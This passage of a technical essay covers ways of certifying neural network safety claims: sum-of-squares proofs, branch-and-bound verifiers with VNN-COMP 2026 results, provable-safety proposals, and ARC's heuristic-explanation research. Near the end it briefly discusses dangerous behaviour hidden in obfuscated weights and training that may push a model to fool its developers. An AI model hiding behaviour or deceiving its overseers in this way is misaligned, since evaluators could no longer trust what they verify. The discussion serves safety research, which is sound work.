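The first two terms on the right expand to x² + y² − 4x²y² + x²y⁴ + x⁴y². The third expands to x⁶y² + 2x⁴y⁴ + x²y⁶ − 4x⁴y² − 4x²y⁴ + 4x²y². When we add them, the x²y² terms cancel, the coefficients of x⁴y² and x²y⁴ both become 1 − 4 = −3, and the two sides agree.

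The right side is never negative, and x² + y² is positive everywhere except at the origin. So M ≥ 0 away from the origin, and M = 1 at the origin.

A computer can also search for the multiplier q. Once we fix the degree of q, its coefficients and the entries of a Gram matrix for pq appear only linearly in the equations, so we can search for both with a single semidefinite program. If the search fails, we raise the degree of q and try again. Artin's theorem guarantees that for every nonnegative polynomial some degree works, although the best general bound on that degree is a tower of five exponentials. For M, the multiplier adds little computation, because the product has degree eight and its Gram matrix has 15 rows instead of 10.

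### Putinar's theorem and the Lasserre hierarchy

Safety claims about neural networks usually concern a bounded set of inputs, and for bounded sets there is a more convenient theorem. Let K be the set of points where g₁(x) ≥ 0, …, gₘ(x) ≥ 0 for some polynomials gᵢ. One way to prove that f is nonnegative on K is to find sums of squares σ₀, …, σₘ with

f = σ₀ + σ₁g₁ + … + σₘgₘ.

At every point of K, each term on the right is at least zero. Mihai Putinar proved in 1993 that such an expression exists under two conditions:

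- f is strictly positive at every point of K;
- for some number R, the polynomial R² − x₁² − … − xₙ² has an expression of the same form.

The second condition forces K to lie inside a ball of radius R, so K is compact, meaning closed and bounded. This condition is easy to meet in practice. If we already know that K lies in some ball, we can add the inequality for that ball to the list without changing K.

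The first condition matters more. Suppose K is the interval from −1 to 1 and we describe it by the single inequality (1 − x²)³ ≥ 0. The polynomial f = 1 − x² is nonnegative on K and zero at both ends. If f equaled σ₀ + σ₁(1 − x²)³, then σ₀ would be zero at x = 1, and a sum of squares that is zero at x = 1 is divisible by (x − 1)². The sum would then be divisible by (x − 1)², but f is not. So f has no certificate of this form. If we describe the same interval by 1 − x² ≥ 0 instead, the same f has a certificate, with σ₀ = 0 and σ₁ = 1.

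Putinar's theorem does not limit the degree of the σᵢ. In 2001 Jean Bernard Lasserre turned it into a sequence of computations, now called the Lasserre hierarchy, that bounds the minimum of f over K from below:

1. Choose a level r and look for a number γ and sums of squares with f − γ = σ₀ + σ₁g₁ + … + σₘgₘ, where no term on the right has degree above 2r.
2. Write each σᵢ with a Gram matrix and match coefficients. This gives a semidefinite program.
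3. Solve it for the largest γ, which is then a proven lower bound on f over K.
4. If the bound is too low to prove the claim, increase r by one and repeat.

The bound never gets worse from one level to the next, because every certificate at level r is also valid at level r + 1. It also converges to the true minimum m, because f − (m − ε) is strictly positive on K for every ε > 0 and so has a certificate at some level by Putinar's theorem.

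On the whole plane, the sum-of-squares method gives no lower bound for M at all. On a disc it does. For the disc of radius 2, where 4 − x² − y² ≥ 0, we have

M + 11 = x²y²(x² + y²) + (3/2)(x² − 2)² + (3/2)(y² − 2)² + (3/2)(x² + y²)(4 − x² − y²).

The first three terms are sums of squares, and the last is a sum of squares times the polynomial that defines the disc. This certificate has degree six, so level 3 of the hierarchy proves that M ≥ −11 on the disc. The true minimum is 0, and the bounds from higher levels converge to it.

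The hierarchy also applies to ReLU networks, even though they are not polynomials. The equation y = max(x, 0) holds exactly when y ≥ 0, y ≥ x and y(y − x) = 0. If we treat every unit's output as a separate variable, a claim about the network becomes a claim about a polynomial on a compact set. By Putinar's theorem, every claim that holds with a positive margin has a certificate at some level of the hierarchy. The barrier that Mao and colleagues proved for convex relaxations does not apply, because the sums of squares may contain variables from all the layers at once.

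The difficulty is the size of the Gram matrices. Each of the aircraft collision avoidance networks that Katz and colleagues studied has 5 inputs and 300 ReLU units, which makes 305 variables. Unless we exploit the network's structure, the largest Gram matrix has 306 rows at level 1, 46,971 at level 2 and about 4.8 million at level 3.

Approximations to such certificates that need less computation already prove more about real networks. Chiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification*, note that semidefinite relaxations still take a prohibitive amount of computation for networks with more than 10,000 neurons. They worked on perturbations bounded in Euclidean distance, so the allowed inputs form a ball. Fast verifiers often enclose this ball in a box, but in n dimensions the box's corners are √n times as far from the centre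 as the ball's surface, or 28 times as far for a 784-pixel image. A layer's weights also stretch and tilt the ball, and earlier semidefinite methods lost precision by enclosing the tilted shape in an axis-aligned one.

Chiu and colleagues keep the tilted shape. Requiring a matrix to be positive semidefinite takes more computation, so they use a stricter condition based on diagonal dominance. A symmetric matrix is diagonally dominant if each diagonal entry is at least as large as the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in its row, and every such matrix is positive semidefinite. They tested the method on five networks that classify handwritten digits or small photographs. Certified accuracy, the share of test inputs proved to be classified correctly under every allowed perturbation, rose by between 17% and 57.5% over the best earlier methods. With branch and bound added, the gains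 were between 27% and 63.5%. The networks and the allowed perturbations were the same throughout, so the gains came from true claims that earlier methods had failed to prove.

### Splitting the proof into cases

Raising the degree enlarges a certificate class, and so does allowing several identities, each for a different part of the space. Ahmadi and colleagues call the second approach a disjunctive sum of squares and illustrate it on M with two cases.

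If xy ≥ 0, use

M = (1 − xy)² + (x²y − xy²)² + 2xy(1 − xy)².

All three terms are nonnegative in this case. To check the identity, expand them:

(1 − xy)² = 1 − 2xy + x²y²

(x²y − xy²)² = x⁴y² − 2x³y³ + x²y⁴

2xy(1 − xy)² = 2xy − 4x²y² + 2x³y³.

The terms in xy and x³y³ cancel, and x²y² − 4x²y² = −3x²y², which leaves M.

If xy < 0, use

M = (1 + xy)² + (x²y + xy²)² − 2xy(1 + xy)².

This follows from the first identity by replacing y with −y, since M does not change when y changes sign.

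M is not a sum of squares because squares cannot produce its term −3x²y². Here the term 2xy(1 − xy)² supplies −4x²y², and although this term is not a sum of squares, it is nonnegative wherever xy is. Both identities have degree six, the same as M, whereas the identity with the multiplier x² + y² has degree eight. The squares in this proof are simple enough to find with a linear program, which usually takes much less time to solve than a semidefinite program.

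Ahmadi and colleagues prove that using more cases can replace raising the degree for all positive definite forms, which are forms that are positive everywhere except at the origin. For any number of variables and any even degree d, they construct an explicit sequence of increasingly fine divisions of space. Every positive definite form of degree d has a disjunctive proof on some division in the sequence, with no term of degree above d. Unlike the Lasserre hierarchy, which raises the degree of a single identity, this method keeps the degree fixed and increases the number of identities.

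The proof starts from a point on the unit sphere where the form p is positive. Ahmadi and colleagues write p as a sum of squares plus another form that is nonnegative on a narrow cone around that point, which proves p ≥ 0 on the cone. Since p is positive on the whole sphere, finitely many cones of a common width cover all of space. Their bound on the number of cones grows exponentially with the number of variables, and they expect this of any such bound because deciding nonnegativity is NP-hard.

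The theorem does not cover M, which has zeros, so its two-case proof is a bonus. Nobody knows whether every nonnegative form with zeros has a disjunctive proof. One candidate for a counterexample was a polynomial of degree eight in four variables that Charles Delzell found in 1980:

D = x₁⁴x₂²x₄² + x₂⁴x₃²x₄² + x₁²x₃⁴x₄² − 3x₁²x₂²x₃²x₄² + x₃⁸.

A popular version of Artin's method multiplies the polynomial only by powers of x₁² + x₂² + x₃² + x₄², and multiplying D by any such power never gives a sum of squares. But D has a disjunctive proof with two cases, based on the sign of x₁x₂, and again the degree does not rise.

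Dividing all of space equally finely is wasteful in practice, so Ahmadi and colleagues split only the regions where the current bound is too low, a method called branch and bound. They tested the method on 14 polynomials for which the ordinary sum-of-squares test fails to find the minimum. With one way of choosing the initial regions, 12 of the 14 needed at most 8 regions, and the hardest needed 98.

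### Branch and bound on neural networks

Neural network verifiers split in the same way. Fixing the sign of a ReLU unit's input makes the unit linear. For the network x₂ + max(x₁ − x₂, 0), with inputs between 0 and 1, the triangle relaxation proved only that the output is at most 1.5. If we split on the sign of x₁ − x₂, the output is x₁ in one case and x₂ in the other, and both are at most 1.

The same step gets around the barrier of Mao and colleagues. The argument that their two-input network never outputs less than 1 has separate cases for when both ReLU units are active and when one of them outputs 0. A verifier that splits on the two units can use the same argument, because linear bounds suffice in each case.

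Even the algebra inside each case is similar. The two-case proof for M multiplies the inequality xy ≥ 0 by a square, and a network verifier multiplies the inequality that defines a case by a nonnegative number β. *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) uses this to tighten bounds throughout a network. Suppose we want a lower bound on x₁ + x₂, where both lie between −1 and 1. Without splitting, the best bound is −2. In the case x₁ ≥ 0, we can write x₁ + x₂ as x₂ + β·x₁ with β = 1. Since β·x₁ is nonnegative and x₂ is at least −1, the bound improves to −1. For one inequality, the method computes the best β exactly by sorting a short list of candidates, which is fast enough to do for many neurons and cases in parallel. On some problems, it reduced the number of cases by 96%.

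In exact arithmetic, branch and bound always finishes, but 300 units have 2³⁰⁰ (about 2 × 10⁹⁰) combinations of signs, so how well it works depends on how early verifiers can stop splitting.

An annual competition measures this. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports how 13 tools did on a main set of 3,373 instances from 24 benchmarks. Each instance is a network, a property and a time limit, often only a minute or two. The networks ranged from about 100 parameters to 138 million, and included aircraft controllers, image classifiers and small vision transformers. The winner was α,β-CROWN, a branch-and-bound verifier that runs on graphics processors and includes the method of Zhou and colleagues. The table compares it with vibecheck and PyRAT, which came second and third, and with SuperSimple, a deliberately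 basic tool.

| Tool | Proved | Refuted | Not solved | Counted as incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,982 | 1,182 | 209 | 1 |
| vibecheck | 1,947 | 1,161 | 265 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1,586 | 1,093 | 694 | 0 |
| SuperSimple | 544 | 1,007 | 1,822 | 14 |

("Not solved" includes the incorrect results.)

SuperSimple first attacks the network to look for a counterexample. If it finds none, it computes bounds with the same software library α,β-CROWN uses, but it never splits. The two tools refuted similar numbers of claims, but α,β-CROWN proved more than three times as many as SuperSimple. Splitting does not explain the whole difference, since SuperSimple ran without a graphics processor and entered only 17 benchmarks.

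These counts do not estimate how often verification succeeds on claims that matter in practice. The organizers of each benchmark choose its difficulty, and many benchmarks allow only tiny perturbations. The network with 138 million parameters appears in just 18 instances, some of which allow only one pixel to change. One benchmark reuses problems from earlier competitions, with the networks rewritten to be harder to verify while computing the same functions.

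A more systematic test covered six image classifiers trained to be easy to certify. The competition's co-organizer Konstantin Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each classifier, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Of the 60,000 runs, 2,994 (about 5%) timed out, with rates ranging from 1.3% to 14.3% between networks. Given enough time, branch and bound would find a proof or a counterexample for every one of these claims, so the gap for this class of networks consists entirely of unfinished computations.

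### When no polynomial is enough

For M, a higher degree or a second case was enough. Sometimes no polynomial of any degree works, and the certificate has to contain a different kind of function. An example comes from control theory. Consider a point (x, y) that moves according to

x′ = −x + xy, y′ = −y,

where x′ and y′ are the rates at which x and y change over time. The claim is that the origin is globally stable: every starting point leads to the origin, and points that start near it stay near it.

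The standard certificate for such a claim is a Lyapunov function, a function V that is zero at the origin and positive elsewhere, grows without bound far from the origin, and decreases along every path. V is like the height of a ball rolling into a bowl. Engineers often look for a polynomial V and use sums of squares to prove that it is positive and decreases along every path. In 2011 Amir Ali Ahmadi, Miroslav Krstic and Pablo Parrilo showed that this system is globally stable but has no polynomial Lyapunov function.

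The function V = ln(1 + x²) + y² proves stability. It is zero only at the origin and grows without bound. Along any path, its rate of change is

V′ = 2x(−x + xy)/(1 + x²) − 2y² = −(x² + 2y² + x²y² + (x − xy)²)/(1 + x²).

The numerator is a sum of squares that is zero only at the origin, so V decreases everywhere else.

Solving the equations shows why no polynomial works. At time t, y = y₀e⁻ᵗ and x = x₀·exp(−t + y₀(1 − e⁻ᵗ)). A path that starts at (k, k) for a large number k therefore reaches (eᵏ⁻¹, 1) at t = ln k. Any Lyapunov function must have a smaller value at the second point than at the first. If V is a polynomial, V(k, k) grows at most like a power of k. But V(x, 1) is a polynomial in x that grows without bound, so V(eᵏ⁻¹, 1) grows exponentially in k and eventually exceeds V(k, k), which contradicts the requirement that V be smaller at the second point.

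As with M, the obstacle lies arbitrarily far from the origin. For any c > 0, the polynomial x² + cy² proves that every path starting inside the ellipse x² + cy² < 4c leads to the origin. But a search for a polynomial that proves the global claim would fail at every degree, even though a short non-polynomial certificate exists.

This example supports the view that the class of certificates is the problem, but it also weakens the hope of finding a better class automatically. The Lasserre hierarchy and branch and bound both have a rule for what to try next, but no such rule led from polynomials to the logarithm. A more flexible approach is to train a neural network to serve as the Lyapunov function and then check it with a verifier. VNN-COMP 2026 included 80 instances of this kind, for a neural network that controls a model of a small four-rotor drone.

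### Letting AI find the proofs

A formal proof language removes the need to choose a class of functions in advance. A proof can combine sums of squares, case splits, logarithms and the inequality of arithmetic and geometric means, and a computer can check it. The remaining task is to find the proof, and Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argue in *Provably safe systems* that AI will do this.

Their argument relies on proofs being easy to check even when they are hard to find. The number of possible proofs grows exponentially with length, so finding one can be extremely difficult. But Metamath, a system for formal mathematics, has a checker that is only 300 lines of Python and runs in time proportional to the length of the proof. People would need to understand only the checker and the specification, the precise statement of what the system must do. They would not need to understand the proof or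 trust the AI that produced it.

Tegmark and Omohundro compare proof search to chess and Go, where AI learned to search huge numbers of possibilities well. They cite AI provers that found proofs for 56.5% of a set of Metamath theorems in 2020 and 82.6% in 2022, and AI has since become far better at mathematics. They also expect AI to break large proofs into smaller ones. If searching for a proof of length 2n takes about 2²ⁿ steps, finding two lemmas of length n takes only about 2ⁿ + 2ⁿ. In the network with twenty pairs of ReLU terms, for example, a lemma about one pair would save a verifier from checking billions of cases.

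Tegmark and Omohundro also use Gödel's completeness theorem to argue that the proofs exist. The theorem guarantees a proof for every statement that is true in all models of a theory, meaning all structures that satisfy its axioms. Since even the largest computer has finitely many states, they conclude that if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, which a powerful enough AI may find.

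They mention Gödel's better-known incompleteness theorem only to tell readers not to confuse the two. The incompleteness theorem says that any consistent formal system with enough arithmetic leaves some true statements about the whole numbers unproved. It does not rule out proofs about a finite machine with a fully specified set of inputs, because one can in principle prove a property of the machine by checking every state. This shows that a proof exists, but the proof could be far too long to write down, and there may be no practical way to find it. If NP and coNP differ, then for any given proof format, some true claims have no short proof, and a better AI prover would not change that.

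Tegmark and Omohundro think provable safety is worth a fair amount of inconvenience and possibly a very large expense, and ask whether human survival would justify spending $1 trillion or $50 trillion. They acknowledged in 2023 that fully automated code verification was not yet good enough for their plan. They propose starting with properties that are easy to specify, such as that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials. Whether broader safety claims can be specified at all is a separate dispute.

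AI has since helped write a program that searches for proofs. Two researchers at Stony Brook University used the coding agent Claude Code to build vibecheck in two months, and it came second in VNN-COMP 2026. According to Ladner and colleagues, vibecheck combines known techniques with a branch-and-bound solver that may be new. Anyone who relies on its answers has to trust its code. The competition requires a counterexample for every refuted claim, which the organizers can run through the network, but it does not require a proof for a claim that a tool reports as true. The organizers describe such proofs as a longer-term goal. Until verifiers produce them, evaluators do not get the main benefit that Tegmark and Omohundro promise, that the source of a proof does not matter.

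Tegmark and Omohundro also expect that the powerful systems people eventually deploy will generally not be neural networks, because the inner workings of language models look too messy to verify. Instead, neural networks would discover useful algorithms, and AI would then turn these into ordinary code with an accompanying proof. The new code could be provably safe, but the proof would not certify the network that discovered the algorithm.

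## The view that an explanation can stand in for a proof

The sum-of-squares test is sound but not complete. Researchers at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI alignment, instead want a method that finds a checkable reason for every surprising truth about a neural network, and they accept that such a reason may sometimes support a false claim.

### Gowers's no-coincidence principle

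Mathematicians widely believe that each digit makes up a tenth of the decimal expansion of π, although nobody had proved it as of 2025. The Fields medalist Timothy Gowers explains such beliefs with a no-coincidence principle: if something in mathematics looks like an outrageous coincidence, there is a reason for it. According to the Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle*, if the digit 3 made up 11% of the expansion, there should be an explanation that would make the excess understandable to a mathematician. The first million digits show no sign of such a reason, so the digits are probably evenly distributed.

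The reason need not be a proof. For example, primes that leave remainder 3 when divided by 4 are, in a certain sense, more common than primes that leave remainder 1. Mathematicians understand why, but the proof that ARC mentions assumes strong forms of the Riemann hypothesis. The Motzkin polynomial also fits the principle, since the inequality of arithmetic and geometric means gives a short reason why it is nonnegative. That reason is also a proof, but ARC is interested in cases where the reason is not a proof.

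### The computational no-coincidence conjecture

To make the principle precise, ARC restricted it to reversible circuits, in which every gate is a one-to-one map on its bits. Let C be a reversible circuit with 3n input bits and 3n output bits. Let P(C) be the property that no input ending in n zeros produces an output that also ends in n zeros. ARC conjectures that there is a polynomial-time verifier V, which receives C and a string of advice, such that

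- for every C with property P, some advice of length polynomial in the size of C makes V accept;
- for 99% of random reversible circuits, no advice makes V accept.

A simple estimate shows how unlikely P is by chance. Treat a random circuit as a random permutation of the 3n-bit strings. There are 2²ⁿ inputs that end in n zeros, and each has a chance of 2⁻ⁿ of producing an output that does too. The probability that none of them does is about

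(1 − 2⁻ⁿ)^(2²ⁿ) ≈ e^(−2ⁿ).

For n = 20, we would expect about a million such inputs, and the probability of finding none is about 1 in 2 to the power of 1.5 million.

A very unlikely coincidence may still not be outrageous, because it may have many chances to happen. ARC's Jacob Hilton gives the example of a possibility that takes 10 bits to specify and has a 1% chance. Ten bits can specify 1,024 possibilities, so about ten of them should occur by luck. For P, the possibilities to count are circuits. ARC suggests drawing them at random, with n² layers of n gates, each gate acting on three bits. For n = 20, specifying such a circuit takes fewer than 250,000 bits. P is so unlikely that even among all such circuits, we should not expect any to have it by chance.

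But some circuits have property P. For example, a circuit that flips every bit has it, because it turns n final zeros into n final ones. The conjecture is that every circuit with property P has some structure of this kind, and that the structure can be pointed out in a short piece of advice.

ARC first tried a simpler property, that a circuit with one output bit always outputs 1. This failed for two reasons. Many natural kinds of random circuit nearly always compute a constant, so the property is no coincidence. A verifier could also do well without advice by testing a few random inputs. Random testing is of little use for P, because finding a violation takes about 2ⁿ tests even in a typical circuit.

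### What the verifier may get wrong

The conjecture requires V to be complete but does not require it to be sound. V may accept a circuit for which P is false, as long as this happens for at most 1% of random circuits. Requiring V to reject every such circuit would make the conjecture equivalent to NP = coNP, which most complexity theorists doubt. For any Boolean circuit B with n input bits and one output bit, let C be the circuit that takes three blocks of n bits, x, y and z, and leaves them unchanged if B(x) = 1, but flips every bit of z if B(x) = 0. If z is all zeros, the output ends in n zeros exactly when B(x) = 1. So P(C) is true exactly when no input makes B output 1. (ARC's post states this the wrong way round.) A sound V would therefore give every unsatisfiable circuit a short certificate of unsatisfiability. Conversely, if NP = coNP, every circuit with property P has a short certificate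 that V can check.

ARC describes a type of circuit on which V will probably make mistakes. Suppose C ignores the first n bits and scrambles the other 2n with no discernible structure. Then only 2ⁿ cases matter, each with a 2⁻ⁿ chance of violating P, so P is true with probability about 1/e, or 37%. V must accept every circuit for which P is true. If nothing distinguishes these circuits from the rest, V must accept the whole family, and it is wrong about 63% of the time.

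The conjecture can allow such circuits because they are rare, but circuits with property P are far rarer. A verifier V that accepts one random circuit in 200 satisfies the second condition, even though almost every random circuit it accepts lacks P. The 99% requirement also applies only to random circuits. Training selects networks that are far from random, and the conjecture doesn't limit how often V wrongly accepts those. Acceptance therefore shows that there is a plausible reason for a claim, but not how likely the claim is to be true.

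### Whether anyone has settled the conjecture

ARC published the conjecture in February 2025. By early December 2026, no proof or refutation seemed to have appeared, and ARC had not revised the statement. ARC expects that if the conjecture is true, it cannot be proved from the standard axioms of mathematics, because a proof would have to show that no circuit has property P by pure luck.

The evidence so far is modest. Eric Neyman of ARC reports experiments in which small circuits with property P had very obvious structure. This is encouraging, but structure is also easiest to see in small circuits. *Amplifying the computational no coincidence conjecture* starts from a slightly weaker version of the conjecture and uses an extra assumption to derive arbitrarily stronger ones, so the exact 99% may not matter much.

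Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, moved the question to neural networks. They first asked which random networks behave like random functions. Using a standard approximation for wide networks, they showed that outputs on different inputs become nearly independent as depth grows exactly when the activation function is nonlinear and averages zero over a standard Gaussian. Tanh meets both conditions. ReLU averages 1/√(2π), so it meets them only after that constant is subtracted.

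Their version of the conjecture uses a random tanh network with n inputs and n outputs. The property P is that no input made up of 1s and −1s gives an output whose coordinates are all negative. They are agnostic about whether the conjecture is true. As written, however, it has a counting problem. There are 2ⁿ inputs, and each gives an all-negative output with probability 2⁻ⁿ, so on average there is one violation per network. If the outputs are nearly independent, about 37% of random networks have no violation. V would have to accept all of these and still reject 99% of random networks, which is impossible. Defining P over only half of the output coordinates would fix this, because the expected number of violations would then be 2^(n/2).

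### How much short proofs lose

ARC's case against relying on proofs draws on an experiment it supported. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues trained 151 small transformers, simple relatives of the networks behind language models, to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. There are only 64⁴ (about 17 million) possible inputs, so a computer can check them all and find the models' true accuracy, which averages 99.92%.

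The researchers then worked out how the networks do the task. A network gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the next smaller one and copies the numbers it attends to. They used this understanding to write 102 proof strategies, each of which computes a guaranteed lower bound on accuracy from the weights. They measured a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations needed to compute the bound.

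| Proof | Operations | Average guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Check every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ | 95.31% |
| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, without the averaging trick | 2²¹ | 34.9% |

The cubic proof relies on a convexity property of these networks. If a network is right on certain sequences with at most three distinct numbers, it is also right on the sequences that mix them. This reduces the number of cases to roughly 64³, and computing the network's components in advance makes each case quick to check. The proof is about four million times shorter than checking every input, and its guarantee is less than five percentage points lower. Making the proof another 16 times shorter lowers the guarantee by 25 more points.

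Sub-cubic proofs give such loose bounds because they have to bound parts of the network separately. Suppose we want the minimum of y + (0.1z − y), where y and z lie between −1 and 1. The true minimum is −0.1. If we bound the two terms separately, we get −1 − 1.1 = −2.1, because the first bound uses y = −1 and the second uses y = 1. Interval propagation failed for the same reason on the pair of ReLU terms that shared one input s. The averaging trick moves the part of the second term that does not depend on z, here −y, into the first. The terms become 0 and 0.1z, and bounding them separately now gives the true minimum, −0.1. On the transformers, this trick doubled the guaranteed accuracy.

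An explanation can shorten a proof only where someone has noticed what the parts of the model have in common. One of the matrices that control attention is a product of four others, and Gross and colleagues tried replacing each of the four with a simple approximation. The actual error was small, but the guarantee had to allow for the worst possible combination of the four errors, which was orders of magnitude larger and made the guarantee useless. They call this problem compounding structureless noise, and they suspect that there is often no short explanation for why such errors don't add up.

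ARC argues in *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* that this makes provable guarantees unworkable for large networks in the long run. A proof has to rule out every way the parts might interact, including ways nobody has reason to expect. ARC instead proposes heuristic explanations, which assume there is no structure beyond what someone has pointed out and give a best guess on that basis. The guess can be revised if more structure comes to light. ARC produced a heuristic explanation for the same transformers, and its estimates were much closer to the true accuracy than the proven bounds were. The comparison is not quite even, because an estimate, unlike a proven lower bound, can be too high.

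### Surprise accounting

If an explanation does not have to be a proof, we need another way to tell good explanations from bad ones. ARC measures an explanation's quality by its total surprise, which is the number of bits needed to state the explanation plus the bits of surprise that remain once we accept it. The first part corresponds to the length of a proof and the second to the looseness of its bound.

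ARC's example is a circuit that outputs TRUE on all 256 settings of its eight inputs. It has two halves that read the same inputs, and a final gate combines their outputs. Each half is a tree of seven AND and OR gates, with some NOT gates.

| What the explanation points out | Bits to state it | Surprise left | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The last gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
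| Also, the NOT gates in the two halves follow a matching pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also, each AND in one half is an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

With no explanation, each of the 256 outputs is assumed equally likely to be TRUE or FALSE, so each contributes one bit of surprise. An OR gate outputs TRUE for three quarters of random inputs, so knowing that the circuit ends in an OR gate leaves 256 × log₂(4/3) bits. The pattern of NOT gates makes the two halves of the circuit tend to disagree, which raises the probability of TRUE to 78.125%. The swapped ANDs and ORs show that one half is the exact negation of the other, so the final OR is always TRUE and no surprise remains in the outputs.

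The best explanation here is also a proof, but ARC does not expect this in general. If the circuit computed a cryptographic hash function, for example, the best explanation would probably treat the output as random. ARC decides when to stop looking for a better explanation by comparing the total surprise with the amount of optimization that produced the behaviour. If the two match, there is no reason to expect a better explanation.

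ARC has suggested finding explanations of neural networks by gradient descent on total surprise, and the table shows why this could be hard. The final explanation, which totals 23 bits, depends on noticing the pattern of NOT gates, but noticing it takes 15 bits and lowers the total by only 0.08. A search guided only by immediate reductions in surprise might miss that step.

### The matching sampling principle

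In 2025 ARC adopted a more concrete goal. The usual way to estimate how often a network does something is to run it on random inputs and count. ARC's *Competing with sampling* conjectures that an estimator with a good explanation of the network can always do at least as well. Suppose a network's output depends on a question c and a random input x, and we want its average over x. According to the matching sampling principle, every architecture has an estimator, and every setting of the network's parameters has an explanation at most a constant factor longer than the parameters, such that for every tolerance ε the estimator

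- takes at most about as long as running the network 1/ε² times;
- has an average squared error, over random questions c, no larger than that of averaging 1/ε² random samples;
- is mechanistic.

Without the question c, the explanation could simply contain the answer.

ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic". Roughly, a mechanistic estimator computes its answer from the network's structure, without extrapolating from tested inputs to untested ones. Suppose a network with n input bits outputs 1 on all 100 inputs tried, but its known structure suggests an average output of 0. Sampling gives an estimate of 1, while a mechanistic estimator gives 100/2ⁿ, because nothing in the known structure links those 100 inputs to the rest.

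The principle is only that an estimator can match sampling, but ARC hopes to do far better on rare events. Suppose a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a one-in-a-million chance. Its probability is 10⁻¹⁸, so sampling would need about 10¹⁸ runs to detect it. An estimator that uses this structure can estimate each condition's probability separately, with about three million runs in total.

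ARC's main success so far is with multilayer perceptrons, networks in which every unit in a layer feeds every unit in the next. ARC's method, cumulant propagation, passes a description of a probability distribution through the network instead of individual inputs. Consider a ReLU unit that computes max(3x₁ + 4x₂, 0), where x₁ and x₂ are independent standard Gaussians. The sum 3x₁ + 4x₂ is Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 5, so we can calculate the unit's average output as 5/√(2π), or about 1.99, without running the unit on any input.

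After the first layer, the values are no longer exactly Gaussian. The method tracks the difference with cumulants, a series of statistics that starts with the means and covariances. For a Gaussian distribution, all the later cumulants are zero. The method calculates how each weight matrix changes the cumulants using an exact rule, but it approximates the effect of the activation function. At the last layer, the first cumulant is the estimated average output. Tracking more cumulants improves the accuracy but takes longer.

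*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) proves that mechanistic estimation can beat sampling on networks with random weights. For networks of width n and fixed depth, reaching a squared error of about ε² takes time proportional to n²/ε² by sampling and n/ε² by the paper's best method. The proof assumes polynomial activation functions and that ε² is at most on the order of 1/n². In experiments on ReLU networks with four hidden layers of width 256, the method beat sampling at computing budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude, and sometimes needed less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. According to ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, it sometimes estimated probabilities 100 times smaller than those sampling could estimate to within 30%.

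These advantages are in the number of operations. The method often took longer to run, because the researchers had not optimized it for hardware. Handling networks whose depth grows in proportion to their width also remains an open problem. ARC has since launched a public contest to improve the algorithms. One entry, *Sampling-Free Estimation of Deep ReLU Activations* (Pepper, 2026), passes such statistics through 32 layers and uses a trained component to correct them.

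Sampling can also be more sophisticated than running a network on random inputs. Importance sampling, for example, concentrates on the inputs most likely to matter. ARC responded to this objection in the discussion of *arc progress update matching sampling*, saying that it expects mechanistic estimators to outperform all sampling methods, including sophisticated ones. Earlier results on trained networks suggest otherwise. *Low probability estimation* reports that in ARC's tests on language models with one to four layers, methods that used the model's internals outperformed simple sampling but did worse than the best methods that did not use them.

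### Objections and ARC's replies

Cumulant propagation relies on the weights being random, but safety evaluations concern trained networks. ARC compares its result to the base case of a proof by induction, because every network starts with random weights. The inductive step, which does not exist yet, would update an explanation after each step of training.

Even if every network has a good explanation, finding it might be infeasible. ARC's answer is a version of the matching sampling principle in which a second algorithm tracks training and builds the explanation as the network develops, in about the time that training takes. ARC thinks doubling the cost of training would be well worth it to avoid a catastrophe.

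This reply gives up one of the main benefits of a certificate, which is that the person checking it need not trust whoever found it. Suppose a training algorithm tries many random networks and keeps one that happens to behave unusually. An algorithm that tracked the search can report this, but the estimator has no quick way to confirm the report. ARC accepts this and does not require explanations to be verifiable. It estimates that making them verifiable would multiply the running time by the number of parameters, which it considers infeasible in practice. An outside evaluator can therefore trust such an explanation only as far as they trust the developer who supplies it.

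Obfuscation raises a similar difficulty. Most cryptographers believe that one can rewrite a program so that nobody can efficiently recover how it works from the finished code. Someone could hide dangerous behaviour in a network's weights this way. This does not refute the no-coincidence conjecture, because the advice could include the original program and the steps that obfuscated it. But nobody could find that advice by studying the weights. ARC's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a researcher's personal account from 2026, proposes the same solution of watching training and recording structure as it forms. An evaluator who receives only the finished weights cannot use this method.

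No analysis of a network can reveal how often people ask it for help with homework, so any estimate of its behaviour in use has to rely partly on samples of real-world data. The same account argues that sampling is a safer way to learn about the inputs than about the model, because training optimizes the model to look good to its developers, and possibly to fool them, while nothing has optimized the world to do so.

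The most basic gap is the lack of a general language for expressing structure. ARC's best guess is that an explanation should resemble a compressed description. AlphaZero, for example, learned board games by playing against itself, so the rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a random seed determine the whole network. That description is very short, but using it means repeating the training. ARC's researchers therefore imagine a series of longer descriptions that take less time to run. The account describes many of these ideas as half-baked, and says that ARC does not yet fully understand a single non-trivial problem in which an estimator needs such advice.

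## The view that safety claims are not inequalities about known functions

Suppose an engineer needs to know whether x⁴y² + x²y⁴ − 4x²y² + 1 is nonnegative, but types the third term with a plus sign. The solver then receives a different polynomial, which equals

(x²y)² + (xy²)² + (2xy)² + 1².

This is a sum of squares, and anyone can check the certificate by hand. But the polynomial the engineer cares about equals −1 at (1, 1).

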